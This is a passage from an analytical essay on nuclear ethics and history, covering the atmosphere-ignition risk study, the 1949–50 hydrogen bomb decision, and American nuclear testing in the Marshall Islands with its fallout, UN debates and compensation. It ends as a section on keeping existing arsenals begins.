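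*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* concluded that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started", according to the abstract reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. It left open a remote chance that a more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and it called for further work because the argument was complex and the experimental basis poor. It also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

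Many retellings include a probability. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. Horgan puts the figure at one in three million, which is nine times smaller. In a world of about 2.3 billion people, the two thresholds correspond to roughly 7,000 and 800 expected deaths.

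Neither figure is reliable. Compton was recalling a conversation from 17 years earlier, and in his 1956 memoir he had given a different rule, that nobody should make the bombs unless the theorists firmly concluded that they could not explode the air or the sea. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. Kent thinks that Konopinski and his co-authors refuted the danger fairly definitively, but they gave no probability and nothing from which to derive one. If their physics was right, the risk was practically zero, so the real risk was that they had made a mistake. Physicists make mistakes in new fields far more often than three times in a million. In 1954, for example, one of the first American hydrogen bombs exploded with much more force than its designers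 had expected.

Compton, Oppenheimer and a handful of theorists settled the matter among themselves. They had good reason for secrecy, since public discussion would have revealed the project to Germany. But secrecy also kept outside physicists from checking the work, and nearly everyone whose life was at stake had never heard of the question. The bombs had already destroyed two cities when Bethe told a Senate committee, as Time reported, that ignition was "extremely unlikely". In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) then addressed the public's worries about the air and the sea.

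Compton had weighed the end of the world against a Nazi victory. This was a reasonable comparison in 1942, because German scientists had discovered fission and nobody in America knew how far they had got. That same year, the German authorities decided not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. Allied investigators found good evidence of this in late 1944, and Germany surrendered almost ten weeks before Trinity. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that there was no German bomb to fear, but nearly everyone else stayed. The war with Japan continued, but Japan was nowhere near having a bomb, so nobody could still say that a worse government was about to build one first. By July the test had a diplomatic deadline instead, because Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and a postponement would have meant opening the talks without knowing whether the bomb worked.

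### Truman's "sacred trust"

Truman (1945) spoke of the "awful responsibility which has come to us" in his *Radio Report to the American People on the Potsdam Conference* on 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing. He thanked God that the bomb had come to the United States and not to its enemies, and said that Americans must make themselves "trustees of this new force". In a Navy Day speech that October, he called possession of the bomb "a sacred trust". He said, in a passage that Time printed, that thoughtful people everywhere knew the United States would not violate that trust.

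Truman spoke of the bomb as having "come to" the United States, although the country had spent about two billion dollars building it. He was describing a danger that his country had created as if it were an inherited one. Treating the bomb as a trust made keeping it a duty, and made giving it up or sharing its secrets too early look like a breach. In the August broadcast he said that the United States, Britain and Canada would keep the secret until someone found a way to control the bomb. But Americans had appointed themselves trustees, and the beneficiaries could not take them to court, as beneficiaries normally can.

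In 1946 Truman's government proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would take over dangerous nuclear work and the United States would dispose of its bombs once controls were in place. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York traces the idea to Oppenheimer and the physicist Isidor Rabi. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, rejected the plan. After that refusal, a government could reasonably claim a duty to guard the weapon it had, but it is much harder to justify building one a thousand times more powerful on the basis of that duty.

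### The committee's advice

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. York, who directed one of the two American weapons laboratories in the 1950s, recalls how badly the news was received. Communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia and were about to complete their victory in China, and Moscow had only just lifted its blockade of Berlin. Most atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that a Soviet bomb would take four or five years. It took four years and six weeks, but nearly everyone in Washington was surprised. Teller and others wanted to respond by building the "Super", a bomb that would get most of its energy from fusion.

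The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, asked its committee of scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and Fermi, Rabi and James Conant, the president of Harvard, were among its nine members. Eight of them met on 29 and 30 October 1949. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written beforehand that he disliked the prospect but couldn't conclude that the country should hold back.

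The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Once designers could ignite the fuel, they could make the bomb as big as they liked by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. A version small enough for an aircraft might devastate hundreds of square miles, and one carried by ship would have no technical limit on its power. Designers could find out whether a design worked only by exploding a device.

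All eight hoped that the world could avoid the weapon and were reluctant to see the United States "take the initiative in precipitating this development". They did not oppose all nuclear weapons. The same report recommended studying how to produce more fissile material, making atomic weapons available for the battlefield and continuing work on "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient. York emphasises the advice on battlefield weapons because people later suggested that Oppenheimer and Conant opposed nuclear weapons in general. Critics also accused Oppenheimer of understating the Super's technical prospects to support a moral objection. York replies that, given the technology of the time, the committee's forecast could hardly have been more positive. Its members also stated their moral objection openly.

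Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex. They wrote that the "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage, that the hydrogen bomb might become "a weapon of genocide", and that nobody should ever produce it. They answered the argument that the Russians might build one by saying that an American programme would not deter them from trying, and that if the Russians ever used it, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with atomic bombs. They hoped the United States could set an example by holding back.

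Fermi and Rabi used stronger language in a minority annex but proposed a more conditional policy. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the President to say publicly that it was wrong to start developing it, then invite other nations to join in a pledge not to. The pledge didn't depend entirely on trusting Stalin, because anyone who wanted a working hydrogen bomb would have to test one, and other countries could probably detect the test.

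These annexes are an early version of the constraint claim, but the committee thought restraint was safe largely because the United States already had a stockpile of atomic bombs. A country without such a stockpile could not have reasoned the same way. Oppenheimer's opposition was also less absolute than the word "never" suggests. At the 1954 hearing that ended his security clearance, excerpted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he agreed that the annex had opposed the whole programme and not only a crash effort. But he said the members had told the Commission that their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent.

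### The reply, and Truman's decision

The main advocates of the Super were Teller, several physicists at Berkeley, Senator Brien McMahon and Lewis Strauss, one of the five Atomic Energy Commissioners. According to York, they argued that Soviet success was only a matter of time, so renouncing the bomb would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They also argued that building it was morally no different from building any other weapon.

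Strauss wrote to Truman in November 1949 that it was unwise to give up unilaterally any weapon an enemy could be expected to have, and that a government of atheists was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. Teller had personal reasons for distrusting Moscow. *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) quotes him on two friends, the physicists Lev Landau and Laszlo Tisza. The Soviet police had jailed Landau, a convinced communist, and Tisza had come back from the Soviet Union with no sympathy left for communism.

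The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable. They also dismissed the moral objection, arguing that war is immoral and that the guilt belongs to whoever starts one. This misses much of the committee's point. If a few very large bombs could contaminate the atmosphere, as its members feared, people in neutral countries would suffer no matter who started the war.

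Truman sided with the advocates on 31 January 1950. In a well-known account of the final meeting, which lasted about seven minutes, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when told they could, said there was no choice. To justify the programme, he also needed to know whether they would build it if the United States didn't, and whether an American bomb would make anyone safer. In early March, as The New York Review of Books notes, he removed any doubt about his intent by secretly ordering an all-out effort.

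In his public statement, Truman said that as commander in chief he was responsible for making sure the country could defend itself. This is an argument from self-defence and has little to do with the trusteeship for mankind that he had claimed in 1945.

### What the Soviet Union was doing

A "true" hydrogen bomb uses a small fission explosion to set off a fusion explosion of almost any size. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out how to do this in early 1951. The dates below come from York, Wellerstein's *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (2012), and Goncharov's history of the Soviet programme, *The Race Accelerates*. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons.

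| Date | State | Test | Yield | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 1949 | Soviet Union | "Joe 1" | about 20 kilotons | fission |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | true hydrogen bomb, but over 50 tons in weight |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | fission |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4" | 400 kilotons | partly fusion, deliverable, but not scalable to megatons |
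| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | true hydrogen bomb, suitable for aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | over 1 megaton | true hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft |

The advocates were right that the Soviet Union was trying to build a hydrogen bomb. A group under Yakov Zeldovich had been studying a fusion bomb since 1946. A second group joined them in June 1948, and within a few months one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, had invented the layered design that became Joe 4. So Soviet scientists were working on two designs more than a year before Truman's decision. Klaus Fuchs, a former Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow, also gave them American ideas about fusion bombs in 1948.

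American decisions seem to have sped up the Soviet programme. Within four days of Truman's announcement, a Soviet committee met to discuss speeding up the work, and by the end of February the government had set a timetable. A month after the Mike test, the programme's overseer, Lavrenti Beria, ordered his scientists to "marshal every effort". The Bravo test mattered more; Goncharov writes that it finally convinced Soviet physicists that an effective method existed and that the Americans had found it. Within weeks, in March and April 1954, they found the same method themselves.

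Fuchs had already given the Soviets part of the idea six years earlier, and they had put it aside as a backup. Knowing that something works can evidently be more useful than having a hint about how to do it. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) went further, suggesting in *The H-Bomb* that debris from Mike had given the design away, but Soviet scientists later said that they had bungled the analysis of the fallout. Bravo's effect is also hard to separate from that of a Soviet decision, a few months earlier, to abandon Zeldovich's design, a dead end that had been absorbing effort.

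Bethe and Teller had disagreed about this in two secret assessments of 1952. Bethe thought that Teller's discovery was largely an accident which Soviet scientists might not repeat, and warned that publicly intensifying the American effort would push them towards the weapon "which we have every reason to dread". Teller called the discovery a slight modification of ideas that Fuchs had known in 1946 and thought that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. Gorelik judges that Teller was closer to the truth. He was closer about how serious and able Soviet scientists were, but they were not ahead, and the years they spent without using Fuchs's hint fit Bethe's account better.

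### What would waiting have cost?

York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. The United States would still have improved its fission bombs and had the 500-kiloton King bomb by 1952 at the latest. The Soviet Joe 4 test in August 1953 would then have frightened Washington into a crash programme. If that programme had taken as long as the real one did, the first American hydrogen bomb would have exploded in about April 1956. York thought the explosion might have come up to seven months sooner, because computers were much better by then and the boosted bombs would have supplied real data on fusion.

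In York's "worst plausible" world, the Soviet programme keeps to its actual schedule and the two countries get the hydrogen bomb within a few months of each other. In his "most probable" world, Soviet scientists have no Mike test to show them that a better design exists, so they take until 1957 or 1958, and the United States still gets the bomb first. York also thought there was some chance, much less than even, that the delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and could have agreed to do without the weapon.

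A few months' lead would have mattered little, since going from a first test to a large stockpile usually takes several years. Wellerstein adds that in 1955 the United States had 3,057 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 200, and also had long-range bombers and bases close to Soviet territory.

York's argument is effective because he accepts that the rival will build the weapon whatever happens, but disputes that going first was necessary. The licence claim needs both. An earlier example favoured the builder by assuming that building first stopped the rival altogether. Here it did not stop the rival, and within about three years of Mike two countries had hydrogen bombs. The committee also wanted research on boosted bombs to continue during any wait, which would have kept the option of a crash programme open, so January 1950 was not the last good chance to act.

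York's reconstruction has weak points. Wellerstein asks whether Teller and Ulam would have had their idea without the crash programme. It came to them as they were finishing calculations for George, a 1951 fusion experiment that York himself says was a response to Joe 1. York therefore has to assume that work on boosted bombs would have led to the same idea. He was also writing before the Soviet archives opened. Goncharov shows that the Soviet search for a two-stage bomb, the type that finally worked, had begun in 1952, before Mike, so the delay in York's "most probable" world may be too long.

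His worst plausible world is not the worst possible one either. In March 1949 Beria refused to let Sakharov's group see the material from Fuchs. Gorelik calls this good luck for humanity, because Sakharov was by then well prepared to understand the material. With faster Soviet progress and American restraint, Stalin might have had a monopoly for a year or two. It is hard to say how likely this was, but the breakthrough still took four years after Beria sent the 1948 intelligence to the group's leader, Igor Tamm, in the spring of 1950.

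Truman knew none of this in January 1950, and it would be unfair to judge him by a chart drawn in 1975. But the core of York's case did not depend on hindsight, because the committee had told the government three months earlier that the United States could answer a Soviet Super with atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi had added that the United States would probably detect a Soviet test.

### Sakharov on Stalin

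Sakharov, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his human rights work, defended Teller in 1989. He wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood the new weapon's potential and would not have given it up under any circumstances. In his view, they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or "a manifestation of stupidity or weakness", and would have carried on in both cases, exploiting the mistake if it was one.

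Sakharov's testimony carries weight because he worked at the centre of the programme from 1948 and by 1989 had no motive to flatter Teller or the Soviet state. The documents are limited but consistent with his account, and The New York Review of Books also found no evidence of Soviet hesitation. However, he was not privy to Stalin's thinking and was writing four decades later. Stalin also died in March 1953, before either side had a deliverable hydrogen bomb, so Sakharov's judgement of him doesn't tell us how Stalin's successors would have responded to an American offer. They did test Joe 4 five months after his death.

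Sakharov and York can both be right. Sakharov's evidence supports the prediction that Stalin would have built the bomb regardless, in which case the majority's hope of setting an example was probably vain. But it doesn't follow that the United States had to build it first, because York's evidence undermines the claim that going first was the only protection.

Nobody can say whether a joint pledge not to test would have worked, because the United States never proposed one. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, urged the government in 1952 to postpone the Mike test because he thought the test would end the chance of such an agreement. The government carried out the test on schedule, three days before the presidential election.

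Some writers still credit the hydrogen bomb with keeping order. The American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026) states that it contained Soviet ambitions. Nuclear weapons in general may have done so, but the Soviet Union had its own hydrogen bomb from 1955, and before then the United States had an enormous lead in atomic bombs. Crediting the hydrogen bomb in particular would require showing that the existing arsenal could not have contained those ambitions without it.

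The committee had also warned that developing the weapon would mean exploding it, perhaps many times. The United States carried out the Mike and Bravo tests in the Marshall Islands, which it governed as a United Nations trustee.

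## American nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands

The Marshall Islands are a country of low coral atolls in the central Pacific. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests there, with a combined force of about 108 megatons, equal to some 7,000 Hiroshima bombs. For most of that time, the United States was the islanders' legal guardian under an agreement with the United Nations. Truman had called possession of the bomb "a sacred trust". The League of Nations Covenant of 1919 had used the same phrase for the welfare of peoples under foreign administration, including the Marshallese. As both a nuclear power and the islanders' guardian, the United States held two conflicting trusts.

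### Removal and trusteeship

American forces took the islands from Japan in 1944. After church one Sunday in February 1946, Commodore Ben Wyatt, the military governor, asked the people of Bikini to leave their atoll for a while so that the United States could test bombs there "for the good of mankind and to end all world wars". Their chief, Juda, agreed and said that everything was in God's hands. But the Navy had announced more than two weeks earlier that it would use Bikini. The 167 islanders lived under military occupation and could hardly have refused, so their consent counts for little, even if they believed what Wyatt told them.

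Wyatt gave the good of the whole world as his reason, at a time when no rival of the United States had an atomic bomb. The main purpose of the two tests that summer was to find out what atomic bombs did to warships.

The Navy took the Bikinians to Rongerik, a smaller atoll where they ran short of food. In 1948 it moved them to a camp on Kwajalein and then to Kili, a single island without a lagoon to fish in.

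The UN Security Council's *Trusteeship Agreement for the Former Japanese Mandated Islands* (1947) gave American rule a legal basis. The American government had drafted it, apparently without consulting the islanders. It made the islands a "strategic area", the only one among the UN's trust territories. Article 5 required the United States to ensure that the territory helped maintain international peace and security, and allowed it to build bases and fortifications, station troops and use local volunteers for that purpose. Article 6 required it to protect the inhabitants' health and to protect them "against the loss of their lands and resources". Article 13 allowed it to limit UN supervision of any area that it closed for security reasons.

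No article of the agreement mentions weapons tests. Articles 7 and 8, on civil liberties and equal treatment for foreigners, make express exceptions for security, but Article 6, which includes duties to protect health and land, does not. This suggests that those duties were meant to hold even when they conflicted with security. Five months after the agreement came into force, the United States moved the people of Enewetak off their atoll to make room for a second test site.

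### Castle Bravo

Bravo, the first test in the Castle series, was the largest American nuclear explosion ever. Its designers expected about 5 or 6 megatons and got 15. The yield was higher because fast neutrons broke up lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers hadn't properly measured this reaction and assumed it would contribute almost nothing, whereas the physicists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere had assumed the worst about reactions that nobody had measured.

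At midnight before the test, forecasters reported that winds at some heights were blowing towards Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 100 miles east of Bikini, but the commanders went ahead anyway. In 1946 the Navy had moved the Rongelap people away before much smaller explosions, but in 1954 it left them at home. This was a separate mistake from underestimating the bomb, because in those winds even a bomb of the expected size would have sent a good deal of fallout to Rongelap.

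Bravo exploded on the reef on the morning of 1 March 1954 and sucked up pulverised coral, which began to fall on Rongelap as white ash a few hours later. Children played in it, and people drank water it had settled in. The Americans evacuated their own weather observers from nearby Rongerik the next day. They reached Rongelap about two days after the explosion and Utirik, farther east, about a day later. The Rongelap people had received enough radiation to cause nausea, burns, hair loss and low blood counts. The dose on Utirik was about a tenth as large.

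The ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, which was outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. All 23 crew members fell ill. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September, and American officials disputed the cause of his death. The United States paid Japan $2 million in 1955 without accepting legal liability.

The worst effects on the Marshallese took years to appear. Doctors found the first thyroid nodules in 1963, and most of the Rongelap children who had been under ten in 1954 eventually developed thyroid disease. Lekoj Anjain, who was a year old when the ash fell, died of leukaemia at 19. Scientists at the US National Cancer Institute estimated in 2010 that fallout from all the tests would cause about 170 cancers among the roughly 25,000 Marshallese who lived through the testing years or their aftermath, under 2 per cent of the cancers expected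 in the group. For the 82 people exposed to Bravo's fallout on Rongelap and the neighbouring atoll of Ailinginae, the estimated share was more than half.

American officials told the Rongelap people in 1957 that they could safely go home. The islanders left again in 1985 because they no longer believed the atoll was safe. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, who monitored the islanders' health, had written that their living there would provide "most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings". Many Marshallese have concluded that the exposure was an experiment. In 1995, a presidential advisory committee found no evidence of this.

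### What the Marshallese asked for

Seven weeks after Bravo, eleven members of a committee of the Marshallese Congress and a hundred other citizens petitioned the United Nations. The committee included a judge, a medical practitioner, two teachers and the superintendent of schools, Dwight Heine. The *Petition from the Marshallese People Concerning the Trust Territory of the Pacific* (1954), which the US Mission to the United Nations forwarded to Washington, called the American administration "by far the most agreeable one in our memory". The petitioners feared another miscalculation and were just as worried about losing more land, which they said "is the very life of the people". The population of about 11,000 had very little land.

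The petitioners asked the United States to stop the tests at once. If others judged the tests "absolutely necessary" for the eventual well-being of everyone in the world and could find nowhere else to hold them, the petitioners asked the United States to move people to safety before each explosion, teach the islanders how to protect themselves, train local medical workers and set aside enough money for lost land and houses. They pointed out that the Rongelap people would have avoided much of the danger if anyone had told them not to drink the water.

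This second request contains most of what philosophers require of a lesser-evil justification. The petitioners accepted that a great enough benefit to the world might justify the tests, and they were asking the United States to show that there was one.

### The American answer

Mason Sears, the American representative, replied to the petition in July in *Press Release #1932* (1954) from the US Mission to the United Nations. He expressed "genuine and deep regret" and called the petition reasonable and helpful. He said that the United States had looked at every alternative, that no other place under its jurisdiction was less dangerous for these experiments, and that it could not leave testing to the Soviet Union alone. He also said that everyone exposed had recovered and that future tests would cause no "untoward incident".

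Sears was probably right that megaton explosions would have endangered more people in the continental United States. But he was comparing sites for a programme he considered necessary, and the petitioners had also asked whether it was necessary. They had written about the well-being of all the world's people, too. Sears answered mainly that the United States needed to keep up with the Soviet Union, but neutral countries disputed whether that served everyone.

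His legal argument was that the Security Council had approved the islands as a strategic area knowing that the United States had tested bombs there the year before, so the right to close areas for security included closing them for tests. This is the best American argument, especially as the Soviet Union had also accepted the agreement. However, Rongelap and Utirik were outside the closed area, and a power to keep UN inspectors out of Bikini does not obviously include a power to expose people on other atolls to fallout.

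Heine came to New York as a guest of the State Department and sat with the American delegation while speaking for the petitioners. He remarked that New York had just arrested several people for letting off firecrackers on the Fourth of July, and said the hydrogen bomb was a "super-fire-cracker" that needed "super-safety rules".

### The Trusteeship Council votes

The petition went to the Trusteeship Council, the UN body that oversaw trust territories. The Council's *Official Records* (1954) report that India's representative, V. K. Krishna Menon, made the main case against the tests. He asked the members to set aside whether the world needed nuclear weapons research and decide only whether a trustee could do it in this territory. He argued that Article 5 allowed the United States to fortify the islands, but that the tests had nothing to do with defending them. The tests had destroyed two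 islands and contaminated 236 people whose land and health the United States had promised to protect. India wanted the International Court of Justice to give an opinion and the tests to stop until it did.

Krishna Menon was right to separate the two questions, because someone can believe that the United States needed the hydrogen bomb and still deny that it had the right to use the people in its care to develop one.

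Syria's representative, Rifai, supported India and thought a court could reach a decision "not based solely on political motives". The Soviet delegate demanded an end to the tests and accused the Americans of leaving the Bikinians to go hungry on Kili. According to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records*, Sears called the Soviet case a set of obvious misstatements. He said that nobody had been killed or seriously injured, and that the tests had destroyed only two uninhabitable "sandpits". The Soviet Union was also testing hydrogen weapons, so its outrage was not very convincing. But Frank Midkiff, the American High Commissioner for the islands, had already conceded that the Bikinians did not find Kili entirely suitable.

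Britain, France and Belgium proposed a milder resolution. Press' *U.N. Approves U.S. Tests* (1954) reported that it recommended the United States continue the tests if it considered them necessary "in the interests of world peace and security". The resolution also called for precautions to ensure that no islander was harmed again and for prompt action on claims. The votes below are from Gerig's State Department memorandum, *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*.

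| Draft resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India: seek the Court's opinion and suspend tests meanwhile | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Soviet Union: stop the tests | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Britain, France and Belgium: continue if necessary, with precautions | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Six of the Council's twelve members administered trust territories, and all six voted with the United States. The resolution also left the United States to judge whether its own tests were necessary. The petitioners had made the tests conditional on a benefit to the whole world, but only the United States ever had to decide whether that condition was met. It carried out 50 of its 67 tests after the vote.

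### Keeping the question away from the Court

American officials were less confident in private. A week after the vote, Meeker (1954), in *Reference of Legal Questions re Marshall Islands Nuclear Tests to ICJ*, reported the State Department lawyers' view that much would depend on how the General Assembly phrased its question to the International Court of Justice, but that the American position was "not invincible". The lawyers advised making every effort to keep the matter from the Court.

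The US Department of State's *India's Proposed Move to Have the General Assembly Seek an Advisory Opinion*, a position paper for the autumn session, told American delegates to assert "a clear right" to test and said it was in the country's interest to "keep the question off the ICJ docket". It gives three reasons: politics might influence the judges, an adverse opinion would force the United States to either stop the tests or defy the Court, and a referral would prolong the embarrassing publicity whatever the outcome. The worry about politics was reasonable in 1954, but the fear of an adverse opinion shows that officials meant to continue testing whatever the law required. A trustee who avoids the court because it might rule for the beneficiaries has a weak claim to a trustee's discretion.

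India questioned the legality of the tests again in March 1956, before a new series began. By then the Marshallese had repeated their plea. The journalist Nic Maclellan notes that Heine presented a second petition that year and that the American authorities suspended him from his post in retaliation. In the *Draft Statement on Nuclear Tests in US Trust Territory*, officials assured the UN that President Eisenhower had personally concluded that there was "no practicable alternative".

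When the Kennedy administration prepared to resume atmospheric testing in 1961, the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Nuclear Tests in the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands* (1961) recorded doubt that the United States would win a court case. In *Letter from Rusk to Seaborg, October 29*, the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, was confident of the legal right to test but pointed out that the islanders disliked the tests and would probably vote one day on their future relationship with the United States. The government held its 1962 Pacific tests elsewhere, mostly around Johnston Atoll, an American possession, and Britain's Christmas Island. This suggests that it looked harder for alternatives once the islanders' opinion mattered to it. It doesn't prove that the Bravo test could have been held elsewhere, because the 1962 tests were largely air-dropped bombs and high-altitude explosions, which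 produce much less local fallout than a bomb on a reef.

### The argument in the *Yale Law Journal*

Two 1955 articles in the *Yale Law Journal* set out the legal dispute most fully. In "The Hydrogen Bomb Tests and International Law", Emanuel Margolis argued that the tests were unlawful because they closed a huge area of the high seas, which belong to no state, and polluted water and air that other countries used. He also argued that they breached the UN Charter and the trusteeship agreement.

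Myres McDougal, a Yale professor, and Norbert Schlei replied in "The Hydrogen Bomb Tests in Perspective: Lawful Measures for Security". McDougal saw the law of the sea less as a set of fixed rules than as a continuing process in which states make competing claims and judge whether each other's claims are reasonable. Navies had long warned ships away from gunnery ranges. McDougal and Schlei argued that the tests, though they closed a larger area, were also a reasonable use of the sea because the closure was temporary, few ships used those waters, and the security of the free world was at stake. They also argued that a strategic trusteeship allowed the tests on land.

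Margolis needed to show that closing the sea for bomb tests went beyond what the custom of naval exercises allowed. Later events didn't settle whether it did. A UN conference on the law of the sea in 1958 noted widespread fear of nuclear tests and passed the question to the General Assembly. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand, which had voted for the American tests in 1954, took France to the International Court of Justice over fallout from its tests in Polynesia. The Court closed the case the next year without ruling on legality, because France had promised to stop testing in the atmosphere.

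Margolis's argument from the trusteeship is stronger, and it needs only two premises. The first is that the duty to protect health and land still applied in a strategic area. The Charter supports this, because Article 83 applies the basic objectives of trusteeship to the people of every strategic area. The second is that the tests broke that duty, which is hard to dispute after Rongelap. A defender of McDougal and Schlei would therefore have to argue that security overrode the duty.

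Defenders of the tests assumed that they served a common interest and not only an American one. Many American allies agreed, and the tests of the later 1950s helped produce warheads light enough for submarine missiles, which made the deterrent harder to destroy in a first strike. But India and other neutral countries denied that they shared this interest, and the islanders had no vote. Defenders also assumed that the tests were urgent, which is doubtful given the enormous American lead in the mid-1950s. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing for almost three years, so a mutual halt was at least possible by then.

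McDougal and Schlei also assumed that the harm was limited and that the government could control it, which the medical record has refuted. They could not have known about thyroid tumours that appeared eight years later, but the government that wanted to take the risk held nearly all the information needed to judge whether it was reasonable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fall-Out* (1955) describes how the public first learned the extent of the danger when the Atomic Energy Commission released its data on Bravo in February 1955, seven months after the Trusteeship Council voted.

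Finally, a balancing test of this kind is much easier to accept if the people who suffer the damage receive full compensation.

### What the Marshallese received

In August 1954 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, warned Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the country could not be effective at the UN while it could be accused of breaking its promises to compensate and protect the Marshallese (US Mission to the United Nations, 1954). The early payments were still small. In 1956 the Bikinians received $25,000 in cash and a $300,000 trust fund. In 1964 Congress gave the exposed people of Rongelap $950,000, or about $11,000 each.

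The large settlement came with independence, under the Compact of Free Association, which took effect in 1986. The United States provided a $150 million fund in full settlement of all nuclear claims, "past, present and future". In return, the Marshallese government gave up its citizens' lawsuits in American courts, which sought about $5 billion. Much of the fund's income went directly to the people of Bikini, Enewetak, Rongelap and Utirik. The Marshall Islands also set up a Nuclear Claims Tribunal to judge individual and land claims, which had $45.75 million to pay awards.

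The Tribunal awarded about $96 million for illness and injury and paid roughly three-quarters of it. It awarded about $2.3 billion more for land, covering the lost use of the atolls, the cost of cleaning them up and the hardship of exile. It paid about $4 million of that, or less than 0.2 per cent, before the money ran out.

American officials have disputed the size of these awards, partly because the Tribunal required a very thorough clean-up, to the limit of 15 millirem of radiation a year that the US Environmental Protection Agency used for contaminated sites in America. It is hard to see why a trustee should owe its wards a lower standard than it sets for its own citizens. Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general whom the Tribunal asked to review its work, found its procedures fair and the $150 million manifestly inadequate. The United States puts its total spending at more than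 $600 million, including health care, resettlement and clean-up.

The 1986 agreement let the Marshallese ask Congress for more compensation if new information showed that the settlement was manifestly inadequate. They did so in 2000, citing the Tribunal's awards and what scientists had since learned about radiation. The Bush administration concluded that the request did not meet the legal conditions, and Congress did not grant it. In 2010 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the cases of the Bikini and Enewetak landowners. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued nine nuclear-armed states for failing to disarm.

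In March 2024, the United States renewed the Compact for 20 years. The Marshall Islands will receive about $2.3 billion over that period, close to what the Tribunal awarded for land, but most of it is ordinary support for government services. In return, the United States keeps exclusive military access to the islands. The package includes $700 million for a trust fund that can help the communities the tests affected, among other needs. It does not pay the Tribunal's outstanding awards, and the American government still maintains that it settled those claims in full in 1986.

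## Keeping the nuclear arsenals that already exist

A government can stop creating fallout by ending its nuclear tests, but it cannot remove the danger from its existing warheads as easily. Nine states have nuclear warheads: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Most of the officials now in charge of these weapons had no part in the original decisions to build them, and some chance of nuclear war will remain whatever they do next.

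### No option without risk

Keeping the warheads means accepting that someone may one day use them, on purpose or by mistake. Giving them up alone is risky too. A rival that kept its own could threaten or attack a country that could no longer deter it by threatening unacceptable retaliation, and allies that had relied on that country's protection might build their own bombs. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had run non-proliferation policy under President Carter, examined this problem in his book *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). In *Five conditions for a just nuclear deterrent*, a summary published in The Christian Science Monitor that June, he argued that steps that seriously weaken deterrence only shift risk from one group of innocent people to another, and may raise it for everyone.

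The danger a withdrawal adds depends on the country. South Africa dismantled its six atomic bombs around 1990 and came to no harm, but it had no nuclear-armed enemy. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to send Russia the Soviet warheads left on its territory in return for security promises, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, doubts the common view that Ukraine should have kept the warheads, because it would have needed time and expertise to make them usable and Russia might have intervened sooner. He calls the dangerous period before a state has a working bomb the "valley of vulnerability". A state that disarms while its rival stays armed may be similarly vulnerable as it gives up its weapons.

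The risk of keeping nuclear weapons accumulates over time. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one within a century is about 63 per cent. Nye cites a more hopeful calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin. If the chance is 1 per cent this year and governments cut it by a fifth each year, the yearly risks (0.01 + 0.008 + 0.0064 and so on) add up to 0.05, so the chance of a nuclear war ever happening is about 5 per cent.

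Nobody knows the real annual figure. Nye also points out that the years are not independent, since the fright of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 made leaders more careful in 1963. But the hopeful answer depends much more on the decline in annual risk than on the starting figure. If governments cut the risk by only 5 per cent a year, the total rises to about 18 per cent. If they don't cut it at all, war is certain sooner or later. An argument for keeping nuclear weapons that rests on this arithmetic therefore holds only while the danger is falling.

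### The conditions for keeping them

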